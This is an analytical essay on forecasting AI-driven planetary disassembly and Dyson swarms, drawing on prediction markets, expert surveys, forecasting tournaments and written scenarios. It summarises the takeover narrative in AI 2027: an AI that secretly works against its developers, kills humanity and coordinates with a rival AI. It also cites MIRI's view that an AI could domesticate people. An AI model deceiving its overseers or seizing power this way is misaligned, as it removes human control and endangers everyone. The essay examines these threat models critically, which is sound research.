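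They expect AI itself to improve much faster. On Metaculus in July 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence.

The series is about futures in which AGI does not cause human extinction, which may have lowered the probability given for a swarm. The community prediction on a separate question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), was 2% in October 2025. Machines that had wiped out humanity might build a swarm with no one left to object. If they did so in all of those futures, and the 0.3% left all of them out, the total probability of a swarm would be about 2.3%. That is an upper limit, since machines could cause extinction and never build anything in space, but it shows that leaving out extinction could change the estimate by more than the original 0.3%.

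Answers from different platforms fit together less well. In *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020), 63 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 2314 and a 25% chance by 2103. Manifold's traders gave the same 25% chance to a swarm capturing 1% of the sun's energy by the end of 2099, although that is 10,000 times as much energy. Both groups can be right only if the 13 doublings from one millionth to 1% happen very quickly. An economy that doubled every year could do this in 13 years, but the two forecasts together leave almost no chance that growth stops after reaching one millionth.

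The conflict is clearer for earlier dates. In *Will there be a year before 2074 when the percentage of renewable* (2023), Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that solar power from space would exceed renewable power from the Earth. A 1% swarm would produce millions of times the power needed to meet that condition. Yet Manifold's traders gave about a 16% chance that a swarm would be finished by the end of 2074. Forecasters also expect much smaller structures to take a long time. In *When will the first O'Neill cylinder variant be completed?* (2021), the median date for the first rotating space habitat similar to O'Neill's design was 2097.

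### What expert surveys ask instead

No large survey of AI experts seems to have included a question about planetary disassembly or a Dyson swarm. Existing surveys cover when AI will match human performance and whether it will cause a catastrophe. The answers are relevant to the early steps of such a scenario, but they can't replace a forecast of the scenario itself.

An early survey shows how much the results depend on who replies. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to answer a short questionnaire, and 170 did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that respondents gave a mean probability of 18% to an "existential catastrophe", assuming that machines would one day do most human jobs. The mean was 24% among people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and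 6% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. About two thirds of the conference group replied, but only a tenth of the Greek group did.

The largest survey so far is much broader. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted, in autumn 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that, if this happened, technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years.

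These last figures come closest to the subject of planetary transformation, but they concern the pace of invention, not what anyone would build. The survey's physical tasks were on a household scale, such as folding laundry and wiring a new house, which respondents expected to be feasible for AI in 17 years.

The 2047 date allows a rough check on Manifold's 4% chance of a finished swarm before 2050. If a swarm would need such machines, and they have an even chance of arriving by 2047, then Manifold's figure implies about an 8% chance of a swarm by mid-century given that the machines arrive in time. This is hard to reconcile with growth models in which a swarm takes decades even after full automation.

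Grace and colleagues also asked about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, giving different respondents one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% when the stated cause was future AI advances, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10% when it was humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more probable than AI advances causing them in any way. Naming a more specific cause may have made the outcomes easier to imagine.

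Neither figure can be used as the probability of planetary change. An AI could use an engineered virus to cause human extinction without altering another planet, and machines could dismantle Mercury while people lived comfortably on Earth.

### Tournaments that tried to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get experts and skilled forecasters to learn from each other. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, it brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues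 found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

FRI then tried a smaller group that worked only on the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the risk of an "existential catastrophe", defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

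The concerned group's median for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would probably come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

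The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This may be the most useful result for forecasting planetary disassembly, because machines that remake planets would probably need that kind of power, or the support of people who have it. Two forecasters can therefore agree about AGI and still differ by four centuries on when machines could start.

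The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. Some also said that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. A sceptic's low number for 2100 may therefore mostly reflect a view about timing.

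### How the answer format moves small probabilities

All these numbers depend on how the question is asked. When FRI asked a sample of college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it first showed people examples of other probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively. Grace and colleagues cite this drop of nearly six orders of magnitude as an extreme example of how wording changes answers.

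The smaller numbers have problems too. Mammal species typically last something like a million years, which suggests that humans have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100. An answer of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower, even though the 1 in 13,000 figure doesn't include any danger from nuclear weapons or AI. People seem to have picked a number that looked reasonable beside the examples, such as the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

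The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the drop. A better test would ask some people for a percentage after showing them very rare events, and others for "1 in X" after showing them common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might make their respondents less easily swayed. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. But specialists have anchors too. The AI briefing for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. Ezra Karger, who works on FRI's tournaments, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

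Metaculus does not accept a probability below 0.1%, so a person who thinks the chance of a swarm is one in a million must enter a number a thousand times too high. The community prediction of 0.3% therefore shows that most forecasters chose a probability near the bottom of the scale, but not whether they meant 1 in 300 or 1 in 3 million.

The format of a question also affects the dates people give. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability that a milestone would be reached by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given probability. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. If a survey about Mercury used only one method, that choice could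 shift its median by decades without anyone noticing.

### Why scores cannot correct these numbers

Weather forecasters learn from being scored every day. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one person gives a Dyson swarm a 0.3% chance by some date, another gives it 3%, and no swarm exists by then, their scores are 0.000009 and 0.0009.

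| Forecast | Score if there is no swarm | Score if there is a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 |

If no swarm appears, the two scores differ by less than 0.001, even though one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. On an everyday question, the scores for forecasts of 60% and 70% differ by 0.07 if the event happens, nearly 80 times as much. Other scoring rules penalize the lower forecast more heavily if the swarm appears, but they also barely separate the two forecasts if it doesn't.

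Many similar questions would help forecasters test such small probabilities. For the evidence to favour 0.3% over 3% by 20 to 1, about 110 independent cases would all have to pass without the event happening. Forecasters can collect that many cases for bank failures or dam collapses, but not for the transformation of Mercury, because there is only one such planet.

Waiting for the outcome is no better, because the Metaculus question about a millionth of the Sun's output is not due to resolve until 31 December 9999. The swarm question is due to resolve at the start of 2036, so if AGI arrives after 2030, five years will not have passed by then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. It proposes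 also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This gives quick feedback and rewards careful listening, but it also rewards mistakes that all the forecasters share.

In December 2025, a Manifold market gave an 18% chance of a Dyson sphere before 2100. Markets are supposed to correct errors because anyone who spots one can profit, but the profit here is too small to attract many traders. Someone who thought the true chance was zero could pay 82 units of play money for a bet that returns 100 in about 74 years, a gain of less than 0.3% a year.

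Few people bet on Manifold's Dyson sphere markets. In April 2025 the page for *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?* listed 13 traders and 842 units of play money, less than the 1,000 units that Manifold offers a newcomer. A related market with the same criteria put the chance of a sphere before 2050 at 9%. In the same month, seven traders in *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* put that chance at 1.8%, using the same threshold of 1% of the Sun's output. By December, three Manifold markets put the chance of a sphere before 2100 at 11%, 18% and 25%. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but an error of that size is larger than many of the probabilities discussed here.

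Some outcomes would also leave nobody alive to collect a payout. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks Manifold's markets, showed a 14% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. A trader who correctly bets on extinction gets nothing, so people who expect it have no financial reason to push the price up. The same applies to bets on a swarm, but only if machines build it after killing everyone.

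A bet on which of two events happens first doesn't need a date. *Which occurs first* discusses one such bet, between a Dyson sphere and a fivefold rise in the world's real GDP. One participant pointed out that building the sphere would itself require far more than a fivefold economic expansion. That seems right for physical output, although Epoch AI and Binder warn that GDP might not record it. Even a well-designed bet of this kind would only show which event people expect first, not whether either will happen.

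### Who has been right about AI lately

Forecasters do get feedback on their predictions about AI itself, and it suggests they have been too cautious. The superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Longterm Wiki records that AI did so in July 2025. A single miss could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries.

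But AI researchers have also moved their dates earlier. Their combined date for when machines will outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both of the last two surveys, respondents moved 21 dates earlier and 11 later. When a group mostly moves its forecasts earlier, its original dates were probably too late.

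This record is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the older surveys suggested. It is a much weaker reason to change the Metaculus figure of 0.3%, which is already conditional on AGI having arrived. Earlier AGI would raise the probability of a swarm by a fixed date, because it would leave more time to build one. If AGI came ten years early and industry then doubled every year, the extra decade would allow ten of the roughly 38 doublings needed for a 1% swarm.

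Being right about mathematics benchmarks does not show skill at forecasting mines and launchers. The record for space industry favours the sceptics, since O'Neill and Clarke expected it far too soon. A forecaster could reasonably lean towards the optimists on when AGI arrives and towards the sceptics on what happens to Mercury afterwards. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* raises a similar doubt about forecasts of extinction. Its writer normally trusts the combined forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold but not on this subject, partly because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant events.

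### Whether surveys make guesses look like science

Some critics think the public defers too readily to AI experts, and a median from 2,778 researchers looks like a scientific measurement. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest mainly on beliefs about history and technological change. A person can know how a neural network works without knowing how fast technology develops over centuries. Fisher and Severini point out that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, attributes part of the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

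Predictions of unlimited progress long predate modern AI. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal output was doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil later reasoned in much the same way from computer chips and concluded that intelligence will eventually saturate the universe. Surveys can show how many respondents accept this step from a measured trend to the fate of all matter, but they can't test whether it is sound.

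Fisher and Severini also describe how a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, signed by Hinton and many others, led the UN Secretary-General to call for action on the grounds that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. He did not mention the deep divisions among those experts. A headline about a median of 5% can also leave out how mixed opinion is, since more than half of the respondents who expected bad outcomes on balance also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

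Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the results are not a reliable guide to the truth. They add that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people's errors are independent and cancel out, but it works less well when thousands of people have read the same few estimates, or when most of them have never considered the question.

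The second problem would be severe for forecasts of planetary disassembly. AI researchers know something about when machines might do the design work, but few have reason to know how fast a factory on bare rock could copy itself or how a launcher sheds its heat. Fisher and Severini want to count a wider range of people as experts. Here that would mean asking metallurgists about refining, engineers about the launcher, and people who study governments about who would permit the project. Someone would still need to combine their answers, but each would at least come from a person who had worked on the problem.

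## Written scenarios and experiments on how detail changes judgment

A written scenario can include details that surveys leave out, such as who would rebuild a planet, in what order and why. These details make the outcome easier to picture, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is. The two best-known scenarios in which AI goes on to rebuild planets or harvest stars came out in 2025.

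### How *AI 2027* ends

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Their story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AIs take over AI research during 2027. Researchers then find signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to AIs whose reasoning people can monitor.

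| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Converted car factories aim for a million robots a month by mid-year |
| 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, so governments open more around the world | Robots and fusion power become commonplace |
| 2030 | Factories and solar panels spread over prairies, ice caps and large parts of the ocean, and the AI kills everyone | Rockets start launching, and people terraform and settle the solar system |
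| 2035 | "Trillions of tons of planetary material" orbit the Sun as satellites, and laboratories and data centres fill the Earth's surface | Change has probably become much more dramatic, with no amounts given |

In both endings of *AI 2027*, robot production begins in existing factories. In the slowdown ending, the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. AIs then speed up the conversion by directing every worker and supplier.

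The story covers space in much less detail. In the notes to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the AI goes to space for resources. They add that it could harvest Mercury and the asteroids instead if it wanted to preserve the Earth. They don't describe the mines, the launchers or the satellites. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly divide up the resources of space in July 2028, before anyone can reach most of them.

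*AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, but its five writers state that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They consider their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They think the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. They give no such range for the events of 2035.

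### Checking the endings against the story's own numbers

If the "trillions of tons" in the race ending means three trillion tonnes, that is only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass. Spread as thinly as Armstrong and Sandberg expect, it would catch about 0.001% of the Sun's light. Someone who believed every word of the race ending should therefore answer "no" if asked whether machines will have dismantled a planet, or built a swarm that catches 1% of the Sun's light, by 2035. The ending counts as an extreme physical transformation because of what happens to the Earth's surface.

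That part is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in their notes that economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten the doubling time from 20 years to about eight months. If the zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and grow at that rate, they will have built roughly 40 million by early 2030. That is one robot for every 12 or 13 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, yet by then the robot economy in the scenario has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. This would require later doublings to be much faster, or most of the new machinery to be simpler equipment, such as solar panels, rather than robots.

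The satellites are easier to explain. At the same growth rate, there would be about eight billion robots by the start of 2035. To launch three trillion tonnes over three years, each robot would have to handle about 125 tonnes a year, about nine times what people now mine and harvest per person. That is plausible for machines that work day and night with good equipment, if the growth is possible. But the growth is faster than most growth models allow for the early doublings.

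The notes also weaken the case for the 2035 date. According to them, the AI can be patient because starting on space a few years later would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach. By 2030 it has no rivals and no people left to stop it, so it has little reason to hurry. Forecasters could accept the story up to that point and still expect the satellites decades later.

### Chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

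In chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe a superintelligence that pushes its technology to the limits of physics. It builds tiny molecular machines, uses the oceans as coolant until they boil, and draws hydrogen out of stars to burn in its own reactors. It may meet aliens hundreds of millions of years later.

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the chapter as their best guess at what is physically possible, though they are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to physical limits than they are about the specific technologies. They add that it doesn't matter how close it gets, because the consequences would very likely extend beyond one planet either way.

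This kind of reasoning sometimes works. An engineer in 1900 who knew nothing of modern gas turbines could have predicted that power stations would get closer to the theoretical limit on turning heat into work. But airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, though physics would allow higher speeds, because flying faster uses too much fuel and makes too much noise. The argument from limits needs an extra assumption, that for the AI the benefits of getting closer to the limit would outweigh the drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence with large ambitions would always have a use for more energy and matter, but that is a claim about its goals, which physics can't settle.

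Knowing a physical limit also doesn't tell forecasters the order of events. Heating and evaporating the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which is all the sunlight that reaches the Earth over nearly 700 years. A swarm of solar collectors that caught 1% of the Sun's light would collect that much in about 16 minutes. An AI that boiled the oceans within a human lifetime would first need a huge supply of power from space or fusion, and a dated forecast would have to include the time to build that supply.

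### Objections to the dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the story is very effective as fiction but not a work of science. He argued that it persuades mostly through storytelling. Much of his case was about speed. He doubted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and pointed out that people had once promised driverless cars by 2017. He argued that every later event in the story depends on AI agents reaching that level, so a delay there would delay the rest. He also noted that only one of the three forecasts in the scenario's appendix gave even odds of superhuman coding by 2027.

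MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives its writer's personal views, agrees with far more of the story but calls it "unrealistically smooth". Kokotajlo's team built the story by repeatedly choosing a plausible next step. That method leaves out wars, scandals and sudden changes in the law, each of which is unlikely but can cause long delays.

Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 75% chance of taking six months and a 25% chance of taking two years. If every stage takes the more likely six months, the project takes 30 months. But there is a 76% chance that at least one stage will take two years, and the average total is 52.5 months. The MIRI essay estimates a similar gap for AI, with the end of 2027 as the most likely time for humans to lose control and 2030 or 2031 as the median.

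These are good reasons to doubt the 2035 date, but they don't show that the physical endings won't happen. If AI reaches the necessary abilities ten years late, it could still cover the Earth with factories.

### Objections to the endings

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin sets the dates aside, accepts that technology might advance very fast, and asks why only the attacker benefits. The AI 2027 scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and lists Dyson swarms as an emerging technology by 2030, yet people in it are still as easy to kill with a virus as they are today.

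Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, instant testing by a factor of three and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

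In the race ending, however, no second AI is on humanity's side. The American and Chinese AIs have agreed on a common successor, Consensus-1, which runs on both countries' chips. Buterin recognises that his defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control local security everywhere. The disagreement is therefore about whether one system will end up with nearly all the power, as the story assumes.

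The MIRI essay disputes the same scene for the opposite reason. Its writer thinks an AI that powerful wouldn't need a biological weapon and could instead domesticate people or kill them with ordinary robots. He also expects crude nanotechnology to arrive earlier than it does in the story, and fewer of the robots to be humanoid. These changes would alter how the race ending happens but not much of its physical outcome.

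Even if Buterin is right, his argument makes only one route to a transformed planet less likely, in which an AI first removes everyone who might object. Survivors might transform planets themselves, as they do in the slowdown ending, or several AIs might compete for space. Marcus goes further and doubts that machines would develop the drives the story gives them. If they never do, any rebuilding of planets would depend on what people want.

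### How the early predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project filled the first part of the scenario with figures that people could check. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, 51 months after the scenario's publication instead of 33. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

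Some individual predictions came much closer. The scenario has AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* records that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82% by the end of September.

The team's dates then moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters on the team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI so good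 that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

Lifland and colleagues warn that their modelling may contain errors, and METR's range is wide. Still, an AI-driven speed-up of that size is evidence against Marcus's view that AI was unlikely to become great at AI research. His objection now looks weaker on that step than on the later ones.

None of these grades tests the scenario's endings. They cover software, computing power and the pace of research, and the first large physical prediction, a million robots a month, is for 2028. The team treated the two subjects separately in an earlier revision. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the team then put superintelligence in 2034 and no longer gave a date for the destruction of humanity.

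Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same limit. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, he correctly predicted chatbots, limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares the scenario to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though this assessment isn't independent, because Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The earlier scenario is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands the AI industry, but it had little to do with mines or rockets.

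### Experiments on added detail

Marcus compares the appeal of *AI 2027* to an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction error.

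Critics have replied that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because each participant saw only one version of the question. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both events happening: the Soviet Union invading Poland and the two powers breaking off relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although its question required an extra event.

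Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a random death had a particular cause. The students gave natural causes a 58% chance, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

| Event | Short description | With more detail |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers break off relations in 1983 | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
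| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people in 1983 | 2.2% | 3.1%, when an earthquake in California causes it |
| A death has a natural cause | 58% | 73%, adding three separate causes |
| A death has an unnatural cause | 32% | 53%, adding three separate causes |

The estimates for the two short descriptions of death add up to 90%, and those for the six specific causes add up to 126%. A survey that asked separately about dismantling Mercury, building a swarm from asteroids and covering the Earth with factories would probably get a higher total than one that asked a single question covering all three. A writer who publishes a vivid story about each could have the same effect on readers.

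Leaving possibilities out causes the opposite mistake. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start. With the full list, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. When the researchers removed several major causes, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Someone who never reads about planetary disassembly may similarly give it too little weight under "anything else".

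### Scenario exercises with experts

Specialists make these mistakes too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which he asked experts to imagine in detail how different futures might come about for countries they had studied, such as Canada with or without Quebec. Only one future on each list could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the exercise the experts' probabilities added up to more than 1.

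The exercises had the largest effect on the experts who were most willing to consider different points of view, and who usually forecast better than the others. These experts found a plausible path to almost every future and gave too much probability to dramatic changes, most of which never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate. Scaling the probabilities down makes them add up to 1 again, but the forecaster still doesn't know which ones were too high.

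Barbara Mellers and colleagues later reported a more encouraging experiment in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more. The scenario training also warned people against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1, so its benefit may have come partly from those warnings.

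Most questions in that tournament closed within about a year. Neither experiment can show whether stories improve forecasts for 2060, but together they suggest that imagining futures is risky unless forecasters also check the arithmetic.

### Multiplying the steps of a story

Suppose a story about Mercury has ten steps, from AI that automates research to the launch of the planet's last rocks, and a reader gives each step an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the probability of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step it would be 35%, and at 70% only 3%. If the first three steps come true, the 11% rises to 21%, so early successes are evidence for the whole story but leave the ending unlikely.

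Marcus did a similar calculation for the race ending. He assumed eight steps with a 5% chance each, which gives about 4 in 100 billion, and called the result indistinguishable from zero. He described 5% as generous but did not estimate each step separately. At 50% per step, the result would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. He also treated the steps as independent, although an AI that could take over a government would also be more likely to succeed at building factories.

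Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. People divide an outcome into many steps, underestimate how likely each becomes once the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. One win doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start.

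Marcus's calculation has another problem. He writes that if one step is late, the whole timeline moves back, and that if one step fails, the whole scenario fails. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for steps that might never happen, but for steps that might happen late, a forecaster would have to add up the delays.

Even a correct product gives the probability of only one story. If three other routes to the same outcome each had a 5% chance, and only one of the four could happen, the outcome would have a 26% chance instead of 11%. Critics therefore can't rule out an outcome by finding a flaw in one story that leads to it, nor can writers show that the outcome is likely by making the story convincing.

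### The case for writing scenarios anyway

Kokotajlo's team argues that describing the whole picture raises questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and compares them to the US military's war games about Taiwan. The team writes that the project would have lost much of its value if they had claimed only that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Concrete predictions also let others check later who was right.

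Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes include a calculation to support Kokotajlo's comparison with a car factory that makes its own weight in cars within a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes. They estimate from the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building that the factory itself weighs well under a million tonnes. Because they give the calculation, a reader can see what it leaves out. The factory relies on steel mills, chip plants and mines for its parts and materials, and an estimate of industry's doubling time would have to include their weight too.

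Scenarios can also help people take unfamiliar outcomes seriously. "AI might transform the Earth's surface" is easy to dismiss because it brings nothing specific to mind. A story in which companies turn car factories into robot factories gives a sceptic specific claims to dispute, such as how long the conversion would take. Examining those claims can make the outcome seem more plausible, or less plausible if a step turns out to be harder than it first seemed.

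The MIRI essay suggests collecting statistics on how the tabletop exercises ended. That would give forecasters a set of outcomes instead of one story, but not a reliable probability. If 20 of the 25 games ended with an AI takeover, that 80% rate would partly reflect the rules and who agreed to play. It would still help to know which decisions usually led to which endings.

Kokotajlo's team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Comparing the two scenarios helps readers notice how much depends on a single decision. But the team wrote the second to show what it thinks should happen, so readers can't treat the two as equally likely or as the only possibilities.

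### Using a scenario in a forecast

A scenario is most useful for finding the steps a forecast depends on. For the race ending, these include a rapid conversion of factories, doublings that get much faster after 2028, a single AI with nearly all the power, and a reason for that AI to go into space soon. Forecasters can look for evidence on each step and ask whether the outcome could happen without it. They can also use the story to choose early signs to watch, such as the number of robots made in 2028.

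Because detail raises people's estimates, a forecaster should write down the probabilities that the bare outcome will and won't happen before reading the story. If the story raises the estimate, the forecaster should be able to say which fact or argument was new. For example, it is reasonable to raise the estimate because the story better explains how robots could build factories, but not because it describes the finished laboratories memorably.

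## How to assign a probability and how much weight to give it

A forecaster who knows which steps a scenario depends on can give each step a probability and multiply them. Suppose the event is "a planet is being dismantled by 2100", which counts as true if machines have carried away at least a millionth of the mass of one of the eight planets by then. For Mercury, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, about as much as people would mine and harvest in 3,000 years at the current rate.

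### A chain of four steps

On the most direct route, AI and robots become able to do nearly all human work by about 2060. Industry then doubles every year or faster, and much of it moves off the Earth. Finally, someone or something chooses a planet as the source of material. Starting in 2060 leaves 40 years before 2100, enough for about ten annual doublings on Earth and 28 on Mercury. Those 28 doublings would turn a million tonnes of machinery into about a millionth of Mercury's mass.

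| Step, assuming the steps above it have happened | Sceptical | Believing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots can do nearly all human work by 2060 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Industry doubles every year or faster | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Industry moves off the Earth on a large scale | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Someone or something chooses a planet as the source | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| All four | 0.015% | About 17% | About 1,100 |

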